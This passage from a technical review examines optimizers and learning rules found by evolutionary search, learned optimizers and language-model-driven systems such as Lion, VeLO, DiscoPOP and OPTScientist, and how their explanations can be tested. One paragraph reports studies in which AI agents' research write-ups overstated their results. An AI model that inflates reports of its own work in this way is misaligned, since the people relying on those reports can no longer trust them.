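$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$
$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\left(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right)$$
$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The first line blends the stored average with the new gradient. The second moves every parameter by the same amount, $\alpha$, in the direction that the blend indicates. It also shrinks the parameter slightly, which is called weight decay, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. AdamW, the starting point of the search, has the same kind of weight decay. The third line updates the stored average.

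Because the two coefficients differ, the new gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the blend, while the one before it has 0.009 and the one before that 0.0089. The latest gradient therefore counts about 11 times as much as the previous one, even though older gradients fade slowly from the average. If the gradient has been 1 for a long time, a new gradient of −5 gives a blend of 0.4, so the parameter keeps moving the same way. Only a gradient below −9 would reverse the direction at once.

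Chen and colleagues tested whether Lion needs both coefficients by training two sizes of vision transformer, a type of image-recognition network, with only one.

| Optimizer | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| One coefficient, 0.9 | 78.2% | 79.5% |
| One coefficient, 0.99 | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| AdamW | 78.9% | 80.1% |

With one coefficient, Lion is the same as signed momentum, a hand-designed rule, and loses its lead over AdamW. The second coefficient clearly matters on these networks, but the ablation doesn't show why it helps to combine a long memory with a heavy weight on the latest gradient.

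### The discoverers' explanation

Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise to the updates, and that this noise keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. Their evidence comes from a vision transformer that had a higher training loss with Lion than with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but was more accurate on new images (77.4% against 75.5%). When they added small random numbers to the trained weights, the loss was 1.37 for Lion's network and 3.74 for AdamW's. Lion had evidently found a flatter region of the loss, which often goes with better performance on new data.

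These measurements show that the two optimizers reach different kinds of solution, but not that noise is the reason. Lion's advantage over AdamW grew with the batch size, and the researchers expect it to disappear for batches smaller than about 64 images. Since larger batches make the gradients less noisy, this seems to count against the idea that noise helps, although added noise could help more when the gradients have little of their own. Adding comparable noise to AdamW's updates would have been a more direct test.

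### A bound on every weight

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a different kind of explanation. In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, they proved that Lion with weight decay $\lambda$ minimizes the loss while keeping every weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$.

The bound exists because the sign term pushes each weight with a strength of at most 1, however large the gradient is. Weight decay pulls the weight towards zero with a strength of $\lambda|\theta|$, which is greater than 1 when $|\theta|$ exceeds $1/\lambda$. Beyond that point the decay is always stronger, so a weight that starts outside the bound moves back towards it, and one that starts inside stays inside. Plain gradient descent has no such bound because a large enough gradient can always overcome the decay.

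Chen, Liu and colleagues illustrate the result with the loss

$$f(\theta) = (\theta_1 - 1.5)^2 + \theta_2^2$$

which has its minimum at $\theta_1 = 1.5$, $\theta_2 = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the bound is 2, so the minimum is inside it and Lion goes there. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the bound is about 0.67. Lion pushes $\theta_1$ upward with a strength of 1 until the decay, $1.5 \times 0.67$, is also 1, and the weight stops. The slope of the loss there is still −1.67, so gradient descent without decay would keep going.

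The table compares Lion with gradient descent using the same weight decay, which stops where $2(\theta_1 - 1.5) + \lambda\theta_1 = 0$.

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Lion's bound | Lion's final $\theta_1$ | Gradient descent's final $\theta_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Any amount of weight decay changes the solution gradient descent reaches, but it doesn't change Lion's solution until the bound reaches the minimum, which happens here at $\lambda = 1/1.5 \approx 0.67$. When the researchers ran Lion on this loss with a range of $\lambda$ values, the final loss began to rise at about 0.6.

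They also saw the bound in real networks. When they trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with $\lambda = 10$, all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 within about 200 steps. According to the theory, a larger $\lambda$ speeds up early training by bringing outlying weights within the bound faster, so the best choice is the largest $\lambda$ whose bound still contains the minimum.

### How the proof was found

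The bound on the weights follows from a line of algebra, but proving that Lion minimizes the loss inside it is harder. Momentum can carry a weight uphill for a while, so the loss doesn't fall at every step. Chen, Liu and colleagues needed some other quantity that does. Such a quantity is called a Lyapunov function, and inside the bound theirs is, up to scaling,

$$f(\theta) + k\sum_i \left(|m_i| + \lambda\,\theta_i m_i\right)$$

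where $k$ is a constant that depends on Lion's settings. Since $|\lambda\theta_i|$ is at most 1, no term in the sum can be negative. A term is zero only if the average gradient $m_i$ is zero or the weight is at its bound and the gradient is pushing it outwards. Those are the two ways in which a weight can be at rest in the solution of a bounded problem.

The proof applies exactly to an idealized Lion with infinitely small steps. A similar result holds for real steps, with an error that shrinks with the learning rate.

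The researchers say they found this function by starting from inequalities they needed and working backwards "with some guesswork". Lion's short program made this feasible. Its update uses only the weight, the gradient and one running average, and the sign function it applies is the slope of the absolute value. The researchers could so replace the absolute value with other convex (bowl-shaped) functions and prove one theorem for all the resulting algorithms, which include ordinary momentum and several other known methods.

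The proof would not have worked if the program found by evolution had kept a second running average. According to *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024), the method can't handle AdamW, whose update also depends on a running average of squared gradients, so the paper uses a different argument to link AdamW to the same bound of $1/\lambda$. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) notes that, without a Lyapunov function, the method can't establish that AdamW converges. In this respect, the evolved program is now better understood than AdamW, the hand-designed optimizer from which the search started.

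Theorists have since applied the same ideas to Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix rather than as separate numbers. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) adapts the Lyapunov function from the Lion proof to show that Muon's weight decay also sets a bound, here on how much the weight matrix can stretch any input.

### What the theory leaves open

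AdamW seems to have the same bound as Lion, so the bound alone doesn't explain why Lion sometimes beats it, but it could be part of the reason. In the three pairs of example settings given by Lion's discoverers, $\lambda$ is ten times as large for Lion as for the optimizer it was compared with. If AdamW's bound is also $1/\lambda$, Lion would be searching a range one-tenth as wide. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that a tight bound may raise the training loss while improving performance on new data, a pattern the discoverers attributed to noise. Comparing the two optimizers with equal bounds would help separate these explanations.

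Proofs about Lion's speed don't settle the question either. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) shows that, when the weight decay is small enough, Lion approaches a point of zero slope at the same rate as SGD, which gives no reason to prefer Lion. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives a convergence rate for Lion when gradients often take extreme values. A sign rule plausibly has an advantage there, because a gradient of 1,000 moves a weight no further in one step than a gradient of 1. However, the large gradient stays in Lion's running average for some time.

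The theory also doesn't indicate which bound is best. Chen, Liu and colleagues replaced the sign with related functions that limit the weights in other ways, and the sizes of the weights changed as predicted. Among these versions, the original Lion did best on a vision transformer and a language model, but the order reversed on ResNet-50, which isn't a transformer. They note that the search had used transformers, which may be why it produced the sign.

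"Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization" calls it surprising that a random search produced an algorithm with so much structure, and leaves open whether this was a coincidence. Some of the structure came from people. The search began with AdamW, which already had decoupled weight decay, and the discoverers chose Lion partly for its simplicity and then deleted half of its remaining lines. The proof covers only the six-line program, not the 12-line version, which clips each gradient and takes its arcsin before averaging.

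### Recognizing known techniques

Before Lion, people usually understood an evolved program by recognizing familiar techniques in it. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started with empty programs and evolved complete learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. On toy tasks, the search built small neural networks trained by gradient descent, then added features that the researchers recognized as known techniques, such as normalizing the gradients and averaging the weights over time.

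Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) did something similar with loss functions in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their search rediscovered temporal-difference learning from scratch. It also found a loss that adds a tenth of the predicted value $Q$ to the usual squared error. The extra term penalizes high predictions, and the team could see its likely purpose because researchers already knew that agents of this type tend to overestimate values.

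Recognizing a known algorithm in discovered code involves deciding which differences to ignore. Another program that Chen and colleagues found adds up all past squared gradients and divides by the square root of the total. They say it tracks gradients the same way as AdaGrad, a well-known optimizer from 2011. But the program also caps the stored total at $\pi$, which AdaGrad doesn't do. It multiplies each squared gradient by 0.0015 before adding it, so the squares would have to sum to about 2,100 before the cap applied. The cap probably never matters for most weights, so calling the program AdaGrad is reasonable, but that label depends on a judgement about typical gradients as well as a reading of the code.

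A more recent search shows how even a very short formula can leave room for different explanations. Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, evolved combinations of seven standard terms on small image-recognition tasks. After he merged some duplicate terms, the best result was

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\left(0.73\,\text{sign}(g) + 3.63\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}\right)$$

which is a mixture of a sign rule and Adam. It lacks Adam's correction for averages that start at zero. Marfinetz suggests that a warm-up, which the search also selected, does the same job by keeping early steps small.

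Another possible explanation is the formula's settings. With a constant gradient and default settings, Adam without the correction takes a tenth step about 6.5 times too long, because the average of squares grows much more slowly than the average of gradients. The evolved rule uses coefficients of 0.855 and 0.936 instead of 0.9 and 0.999. With the same constant gradient, the Adam part of its step is always between 0.57 and 1.15 times the proper length. The correction may therefore have been unnecessary even without a warm-up. Marfinetz tested neither explanation, and his results come from a single evolutionary run.

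He also regards the sign term as independent support for Lion's approach, but this support is weak because the sign was one of the seven terms he supplied.

### Programs written by language models

Language models usually write more readable code than blind evolution does, with sensible names and no dead lines. DiscoPOP is a good example of how little this can settle. Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had a language model propose loss functions for training other language models on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Let $x$ measure how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. The usual hand-designed loss is $\log(1+e^{-x})$, which always falls as $x$ grows. DiscoPOP's loss is

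$$(1-s)\log(1+e^{-x}) + s\,e^{-x}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/0.05}}$$

It blends two familiar losses, and $s$ sets how much of each to use. It looks odd only when we put in some numbers.

| Shift towards preferred answer, $x$ | Hand-designed loss | DiscoPOP's loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| −0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Every pair starts at $x = 0$, where DiscoPOP's loss slopes upward, so training on a single pair would at first move the model towards the answer that people rejected. The discoverers noticed this and suggested it might help by acting as a curriculum or adding randomness. Even a one-line formula with a clear description can therefore have an important feature that nobody planned and that has only a tentative explanation.

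A descriptive name can make a rule seem better understood than it is. In 2026, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves code with language models, produced a multi-agent learning rule called VAD-CFR. VAD stands for "volatility-adaptive discounted", and the rule discounts past experience by an amount that depends on how volatile that experience has been. The name describes this calculation, but to show that volatility is what matters, researchers would have to compare the rule with a version that sets the discount some other way.

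### Restricted languages and required theories

Some recent systems try to build understanding into the search. In *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), language models write optimizers in a small programming language built mostly from operations that researchers already use, such as momentum, normalization and weight decay. One model proposes hypotheses, and others turn these into programs, test them and review the results. Before any training, a compiler rejects programs that don't make sense.

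The system's best optimizer, RS-MR, is a variation on Muon. It makes three changes:

- It rescales each row of the averaged gradient before applying Muon's main step.
- It divides the update by a damping factor, which is meant to prevent excessively large updates.
- It weakens the update for blocks of weights where the new gradient disagrees with the momentum or with the proposed update.

On a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, RS-MR reached a validation score of 0.798 bits per byte, where lower is better. Muon reached 0.803 and AdamW 0.898.

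The rule is short enough to check against its description. Its damping factor is

$$1 + 0.3\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{rms}(m^2)}{0.1}\right)$$

where rms is a measure of average size and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The quantity in brackets is never negative, so $\sigma$ is always between 0.5 and 1 and the whole factor is between 1.15 and 1.3. However large the gradients become, the damping can vary by only about 13%. If the averaged gradients are around 0.01, the factor is 1.15 to three decimal places, and dividing by it is the same as choosing a slightly lower learning rate. This part of the rule can't do much to prevent excessive updates, so its stated purpose is probably wrong.

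People will recognize the parts of a rule written in a restricted language, but those parts may not do what their names suggest. Li and colleagues attribute RS-MR's advantage over Muon to its selective updates, but their main comparison is between complete optimizers, so it doesn't show how much each of the three changes contributes. They leave the theoretical reason for the improvement to future work.

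IBM's *CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) requires candidates to include more explanation. In its main mode, each candidate consists of a summary, a written theory and the code. A language model reviews every candidate after testing, and only those it judges both correct and original can become parents of new ones. This gives the written theory some influence over which programs survive.

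How much that influence is worth depends on the reviewer. In an experiment on hyper-connections, which mix parallel streams of information inside a transformer, the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, filled every role, so it reviewed its own theories and would probably share their mistakes. Mroueh and colleagues also ran a version without written theories, which produced one of the results they consider most notable in the paper. That result shows that a search can succeed without a full theory, but not what happens without any explanation, because candidates in that version still had a summary of the intended mechanism.

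### Is a model's explanation evidence?

A person who derives a rule normally starts with a reason for it. A language model also tends to give a reason when it proposes a program, but the search keeps or discards the program mainly based on its score. Suppose a model adds two lines to an optimizer and explains only the first. If only the second line helps, the program will still score well, and the search will keep the wrong explanation along with it. A high score is therefore evidence that the program as a whole works, but only weak evidence that the model's explanation is right.

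An explanation written after testing has a different weakness, because the model already has the result and can fit a story to it. People do this too, and the noise explanation for Lion may be an example. In both cases the explanation is best treated as a hypothesis. It can still be useful because it makes a claim about a particular line of code that someone can check, as with RS-MR's damping.

Direct tests of such explanations seem to be rare, but there is some evidence on how reliably models report their own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI had models try to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models hadn't seen this method and had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their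 best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, but their write-ups overstated the results.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provides similar evidence. Agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. The agents' recurring faults included poor judgement about what counts as publishable research and a failure to back out of dead ends.

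Neither study tested whether a model correctly explained why a working algorithm worked. Reported gains are much easier to check than explanations, because anyone can rerun the code and compare the numbers. If models overstate even their gains, their explanations deserve at least as much suspicion.

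## What does comparison with hand-designed rules establish?

A discovered rule's score means little until we compare it with another rule's. People compare discovered rules with hand-designed ones to learn whether they are better, and whether they are really existing rules in another form. These questions need different tests, because a rule that beats Adam may still be Adam with a better learning rate, and a rule that only ties with Adam may work quite differently.

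### How VeLO came out ahead

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. They tried 15 learning rates for Adam on each task and counted the steps Adam needed to match the loss VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on every task, more than 4 times as fast on about half of them, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. A single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks.

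Speed ratios can make a small difference in loss look large, because loss usually falls more and more slowly. Suppose Adam's loss after $t$ steps is proportional to $t^{-0.1}$. An optimizer whose loss is 13% lower after the same number of steps then counts as four times as fast, since $4^{-0.1}$ is about 0.87.

The result also depends on how much the hand-designed rule is tuned. On larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, Metz and colleagues tried 20 random settings of Adam, and VeLO beat all of them at training a translation model. They later tried 100 settings from a wider range, and Adam did better than VeLO. They think the extra trials made the difference, which is plausible. If 2% of settings would beat VeLO, 20 random trials have a 33% chance of including at least one of them, and 100 trials have an 87% chance.

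Metz and colleagues reported several cases where VeLO fails. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step. It also performed poorly in runs of more than about 200,000 steps. On one materials-science task, it was far better than tuned Adam for up to about 150,000 steps, but its own results got worse in runs of 200,000 or more. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated robot called Ant trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

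These failures all came on tasks very unlike those in VeLO's meta-training, whereas the 83 small tasks were similar to them. The choice of tasks therefore strongly affected how good VeLO looked.

### The independent re-evaluation

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings on four MLCommons tasks. For each task they set a time limit and a target, roughly the best performance any of the optimizers typically reached in 75% of that time. The table shows how many seconds Adam and VeLO took to reach each target. A dash means the optimizer ran out of time.

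| Task | Adam, training target | VeLO, training target | Adam, validation target | VeLO, validation target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 3,746 | – | 7,644 | – |
| Reconstructing medical scans | 5,817 | – | – | 5,728 |
| Recognizing images | 48,341 | – | – | 62,587 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 9,277 | 13,215 | – | 8,779 |

Adam reached all four training targets and VeLO reached one, so Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO does not reduce the training loss faster than Adam. VeLO did better than Adam on validation data, which is not used for training. This is odd because VeLO was meta-trained to reduce only the training loss.

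Rezk and colleagues suggest that some of these tasks reward stopping early, and that VeLO benefited because its steps are slower, so it completed fewer of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because VeLO was the only optimizer that reached all four validation targets when they gave every optimizer the same number of steps.

They also dispute the claim that VeLO has no settings to tune, because the user has to tell it in advance how many steps the run will last. When they gave it 75% of the true number, it reached the training target on the advert task, which it had missed before, but missed the target on the molecule task.

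The planned length also made the main comparison slightly unfair to VeLO. Adam's learning-rate schedule ended after about 75% of the steps, but VeLO was set for the full run, and it tends to lower the loss sharply just before the planned end. With the shorter planned length, VeLO no longer had this disadvantage but still reached only one training target. The conclusion about training loss therefore holds, at least for these four tasks. Only two of the four, images and molecules, were among the six MLCommons tasks that Metz and colleagues had used, and VeLO had done worst on those two.

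The result on the image task depends heavily on the baseline. With equal numbers of steps, VeLO reached a validation accuracy of 72.9%, compared with 69.8% for Adam with default settings and 77.4% for a tuned baseline. VeLO is therefore the better choice only for someone who won't tune anything.

Step counts also leave out how long each step takes. VeLO's steps took 39% longer than a hand-designed optimizer's on the advert task and 18% longer on the image task, with almost no difference on the other two. If an optimizer needs 20% fewer steps but each takes 39% longer, training takes 11% longer overall.

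### Learned optimizers in 2026

In Celo2, from February 2026, Moudgil and colleagues gave up the aim of having no settings. The user chooses a learning rate, as with Adam, and the network supplies only the update rule. They tried seven learning rates and three amounts of weight decay for Celo2. For AdamW, they started from settings that other researchers had found with larger searches and tuned the weight decay further. They report that Celo2 outperformed both AdamW and VeLO on language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, well beyond the size at which VeLO starts to perform poorly. On ImageNet, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. However, it needs more memory than Adam and takes about 1.3 times as long to run.

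*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) describes a different design, an optimizer that stores average gradients from separate stretches of the past. In meta-training it had six of these averages, covering 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. A network with about 37,000 weights sets how much each average counts and how large the whole update is. Meta-training took less than one GPU-hour.

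The table compares this optimizer with Adam at its default settings and with the best hand-designed optimizer after tuning on each task. The graph result is an average over nine small networks that classify items in a graph.

| Task | Choi and colleagues | Default Adam | Best tuned optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny, language (loss) | 3.46 | 3.78 | 3.64 (Adam) |
| GPT-Tiny, language (loss) | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.25 (AdEMAMix) |
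| Vision transformer (accuracy) | 31.2% | 25.4% | 33.5% (AdamW) |
| Graph networks (accuracy) | 76.4% | 73.8% | 76.2% (momentum) |

Tuning the hand-designed optimizers removes most of the learned optimizer's advantage. Across all 12 tasks, the learned optimizer's average gain over default Adam was 5.3%, while ordinary momentum tuned for each task gained 3.7%. The tuned optimizers also had no learning-rate decay, which people normally use. On BERT-Tiny, Adam updated some of the parameters in place of the learned optimizer. When the learned optimizer updated all of them, its loss was 3.76, worse than tuned Adam's.

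On the other hand, tuning AdamW for the vision transformer took 7.5 GPU-hours, more than eight times as long as meta-training the learned optimizer.

Choi and colleagues also report that their optimizer matched Adam on BERT-Base, a model about 25 times the size of BERT-Tiny. Both runs ended with a loss of 7.41, more than twice what BERT-Tiny reached on the same kind of data. Neither optimizer seems to have trained the large model properly, so the tie is weak evidence of how well the learned optimizer scales.

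Choi and colleagues found that Celo2 did 6% worse than default Adam on average and VeLO did 4.5% better, the reverse of the ranking Moudgil and colleagues found. The settings may partly explain the difference. On the vision transformer, Choi and colleagues ran Celo2 with a constant learning rate of 0.001. The best rate Moudgil and colleagues found for their own vision transformer was about 20 times lower, and they lowered it further during training. Both studies show that a learned optimizer can now compete with well-tuned hand-designed ones after a few hours of meta-training or less, but neither shows that it reliably beats them.

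### Comparing two rules update by update

To test whether a discovered rule is a known rule written in a different form, a researcher can give both rules the same gradients and compare their updates. This is more direct than comparing final scores, which can't show whether the rules are the same. One rule trains the learner. At each step, the other rule receives the same gradient and updates its own memory, and the researcher records the step it would take but doesn't apply it. If each rule trained its own learner, the learners would soon have different parameters and different gradients, and it would be unclear whether a difference in the updates came from the rules.

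Each proposed step has a size and a direction. For steps $u$ and $v$, the usual measure of agreement in direction is the cosine similarity:

$$\frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the discovered rule's steps and a known rule's steps is 1 when the steps point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Researchers should tune the known rule's settings to give the closest match, because a discovered rule may be equivalent to Adam with unusual settings.

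Metz and colleagues compared VeLO's step sizes with those of Adam and momentum. VeLO's step size grew slowly for a long period between its warm-up and its final decay, which the researchers had never seen before. However, each optimizer trained its own network, so some of the difference may come from differences in the gradients.

### Grafting

Matching shows where two rules differ, but not which difference improves the result. Agarwal, Anil and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates*, introduced a way to find out, called grafting. At each step, both rules see the same gradient and propose updates. The learner then takes a step with the size of one proposal, $u_M$, and the direction of the other, $u_D$:

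$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\lVert u_M\rVert}{\lVert u_D\rVert}\,u_D$$

For example, take a learner with two parameters, $\theta = (4, 3)$, and the loss $(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)/2$. At that point the loss is 12.5 and the gradient is $(4, 3)$. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 gives the step $(-0.04, -0.03)$, of length 0.05. Suppose a discovered rule gives $(-0.3, -0.4)$, of length 0.5. Combining either step's length with either step's direction gives four possible steps.

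| Size from | Direction from | Step | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Gradient descent | (−0.04, −0.03) | 12.25 |
| Gradient descent | Discovered rule | (−0.03, −0.04) | 12.26 |
| Discovered rule | Gradient descent | (−0.4, −0.3) | 10.13 |
| Discovered rule | Discovered rule | (−0.3, −0.4) | 10.23 |

The discovered rule easily beats gradient descent, but only because it takes larger steps. The direction of its steps is slightly worse than gradient descent's. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would do better than both the discovered rule and gradient descent at its original learning rate.

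Agarwal and colleagues tried every pairing of SGD, Adam and AdaGrad, all with momentum, on an image-recognition network. These are the accuracies.

| Size from | SGD's direction | Adam's direction | AdaGrad's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.4% | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Adam | 74.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| AdaGrad | 65.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% |

AdaGrad does badly on its own, but its directions work well with step sizes from SGD or Adam. The ratio of SGD's step sizes to AdaGrad's grew steadily during training, and multiplying AdaGrad's learning rate by roughly $0.2 + 0.0001t$ made it competitive with SGD and Adam. In another test, several newer optimizers used AdaGrad's step sizes, and their training curves became nearly indistinguishable.

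An optimizer can use different step sizes for different layers in the same step. Agarwal and colleagues usually grafted each layer separately, so the first rule also decided how fast the layers changed relative to one another. On a translation model, they tried to make SGD imitate AdaGrad by adjusting only SGD's overall schedule, but this didn't work as well. *A Distributed Data-Parallel PyTorch Implementation of the Distributed Shampoo Optimizer* (2023) calls layer-by-layer grafting a major requirement for making Shampoo, another hand-designed optimizer, work in practice.

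These experiments used only hand-designed rules, but grafting would work equally well for a black-box optimizer because it needs only the two proposed steps.

### Replacing the learned part

Another approach is to simplify a discovered rule until a known one remains. Sometimes the search has already done this, as when the linear-regression optimizer learned momentum with the same settings people found by tuning, and when DUOS became REINFORCE in the Coin Game. In other cases, researchers have to replace the learned part themselves.

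Moudgil and colleagues closely compared Celo2 with Muon. Muon computes momentum, then orthogonalizes it, which makes the update to a weight matrix about equally strong in all directions. One version of Celo2 is identical except that it orthogonalizes the output of its learned network instead of momentum. Both scale their updates the same way, so any difference must come from the learned network or the tuned learning rate.

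On a language model with 124 million parameters, this version of Celo2 finished with a loss of 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but its final lead was tiny. Removing a hand-chosen factor of 0.2 from the scaling raised Celo2's loss to 3.3679, a change about 25 times as large as that lead. In this test, at least, the learned network did almost the same job as momentum. Their outputs may differ more before orthogonalization, which discards much of the information in an update.

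Choi and colleagues replaced the learned weights on the optimizer's stored averages with equal weights and kept the learned update size. When they did this after 5 or 15 updates, the total training loss over the rest of the run rose by about 17%. The learned weights help, but equal weighting isn't a rule anyone would normally use. Once the six averages are full, it gives the oldest 32 gradients 17% of the total weight, while momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ gives them about 4%. Fixed weights that imitate momentum would be a fairer replacement. From newest to oldest, they are about 0.10, 0.17, 0.25, 0.27, 0.17 and 0.04. If the optimizer did no better with its learned weights than with these, the learned weights would amount to ordinary momentum.

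### A known rule with a learned correction

Researchers can make a learned optimizer easier to compare with hand-designed rules by building it in two parts. STAR, an optimizer by Harrison and colleagues, adds a correction from a small network to the update from a known rule (a mixture of Adam and aggregated momentum). The network also scales the known rule's contribution.

STAR did better than both a purely black-box optimizer and a version of STAR without the correction, whose network could only adjust the size of the known rule's steps. This suggests that the correction does more than choose good step sizes. The black-box optimizer diverged in runs longer than the 2,000 steps of its meta-training, while STAR remained stable for almost 100 times as many steps.

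The two-part design also makes it possible to calculate how large the correction can safely be. In the one-parameter case described earlier, with curvature $c$, a fixed learning rate $\alpha$ and a learned rate $p$, training doesn't diverge as long as

$$-\alpha \le p \le \frac{2}{c} - \alpha$$

If $c = 2$ and there is no fixed rate, $p$ has to stay between 0 and 1. Adding a fixed rate of $\alpha = 0.5$ shifts this range to −0.5 to 0.5. The width is the same, but zero is now in the middle, so small errors in either direction won't push a correction near zero out of the range. Harrison and colleagues proved the equivalent result for many parameters. Their result applies to quadratic losses and to corrections proportional to the gradient, so it is only a guide for real neural networks.

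Splitting the update into a known rule and a learned correction does not completely separate what was known from what was learned. The correction can partly cancel the known rule, for example by contributing $p = -0.4$ when $\alpha = 0.5$. The optimizer then behaves like gradient descent with a rate of 0.1, even though the correction viewed alone goes uphill.

### What a close match can miss

Two rules can take very similar steps and still differ in an important way. In the grafting example, the two original steps have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the discovered rule's step has a component at right angles to the gradient that is 28% as long as the whole step. If that component always points the same way, it adds up over thousands of steps. As with fitted formulas, a close match on typical gradients may not hold on rare large ones.

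Equal scores are even weaker evidence that two optimizers work the same way. After 250,000 updates on GPT-Tiny, Choi and colleagues' learned optimizer and Adam both had an average loss of 4.185, although the learned optimizer computes its updates with a 37,000-weight network and Adam uses a two-line formula.

Comparison also describes a discovered rule in terms of known rules, so it can miss a mechanism that none of them has. VeLO, unlike Adam, takes the training loss as an input. On a small image network, Metz and colleagues replaced this input with the validation loss but still computed the gradients from the training data. VeLO took smaller steps when the network began to overfit, and the overfitting seemed to decrease, although VeLO's meta-training had never involved validation loss. Someone who compared VeLO's steps with Adam's would have seen only that VeLO's got smaller, and could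 easily have mistaken this for an ordinary learning-rate schedule.

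## How can an explanation of a discovered rule be tested?

An explanation of a discovered rule may be a mechanism, a formula or a resemblance to a known rule. Any of these can fit the evidence that suggested it and still be wrong. Researchers have five main ways to test such an explanation.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the rule from the explanation | The explanation contains enough to produce the performance | It leaves out something important, or the rebuilt rule has an error |
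| Change the supposed mechanism | The mechanism affects learning in these conditions | The mechanism isn't needed here, or something else compensates |
| Predict behaviour in new conditions | The explanation holds beyond the data that suggested it | It is wrong or too narrow, or the measurements are poor |
| Use the same method where the answer is known | The method can find a right answer | Its results elsewhere are doubtful |
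| Repeat the discovery with other random seeds | The mechanism is not an accident of one search | The mechanism may belong to one run, though the explanation of that run may be right |

### Rebuilding the rule

A researcher can test an explanation by rebuilding the rule with only the mechanisms in the explanation and training new learners with it. DPO, a formula with two features of LPO, passed this test because it trained agents as well as LPO did. The formula that Cheng and colleagues fitted to their local rules failed it.

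The result means little without a baseline, which should be a rule that lacks the supposed mechanism and has had equally careful tuning. The useful number is the share of the discovered rule's advantage that the rebuilt rule recovers:

$$\frac{R_{\text{rebuilt}} - R_{\text{baseline}}}{R_{\text{discovered}} - R_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Suppose learners reach 80% accuracy with the discovered rule and 79% with the rebuilt one. If the baseline reaches 70%, the explanation accounts for 90% of the discovered rule's advantage over the baseline. If the baseline reaches 79%, the explanation accounts for none of that advantage, even though the discovered and rebuilt rules are still only one percentage point apart.

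Even if the rebuilt rule recovers all of the discovered rule's performance, this shows only that its mechanisms are sufficient. The discovered rule might get the same performance in another way. The evidence is stronger when the rebuilt rule also reproduces an effect that nobody used in writing it. For example, DPO also reproduced LPO's more random policies.

### Changing the supposed mechanism

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the mechanism inside the original rule. A good explanation predicts in advance which way learning will change, and a control shows whether any disturbance of similar size would have had the same effect. The frozen policy in the DUOS experiment and the ablations of DiscoRL were tests of this kind.

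Intervening is harder when two agents learn together, because each agent's changes alter the other's experience. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (November 2026), Haomin Luo and Ersha Li managed it by training an agent with Disco103 beside a partner that was also learning, and comparing that agent with one trained by MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams.

After about 66,000 steps, they made many copies of the whole training state and ran each copy through two stages:

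1. They shifted the first agent's action probabilities slightly, in one direction in some copies and in the opposite direction in others. The partner learned from the result for 928 steps while the first agent's parameters stayed fixed.
2. They returned the first agent to its exact earlier state and let it learn for 928 steps while the partner stayed fixed.

The first agent had kept nothing from the shift, so any lasting difference between the two directions had to come through what the partner had learned. In some copies, the researchers restored the partner to its earlier state before the second stage as a control.

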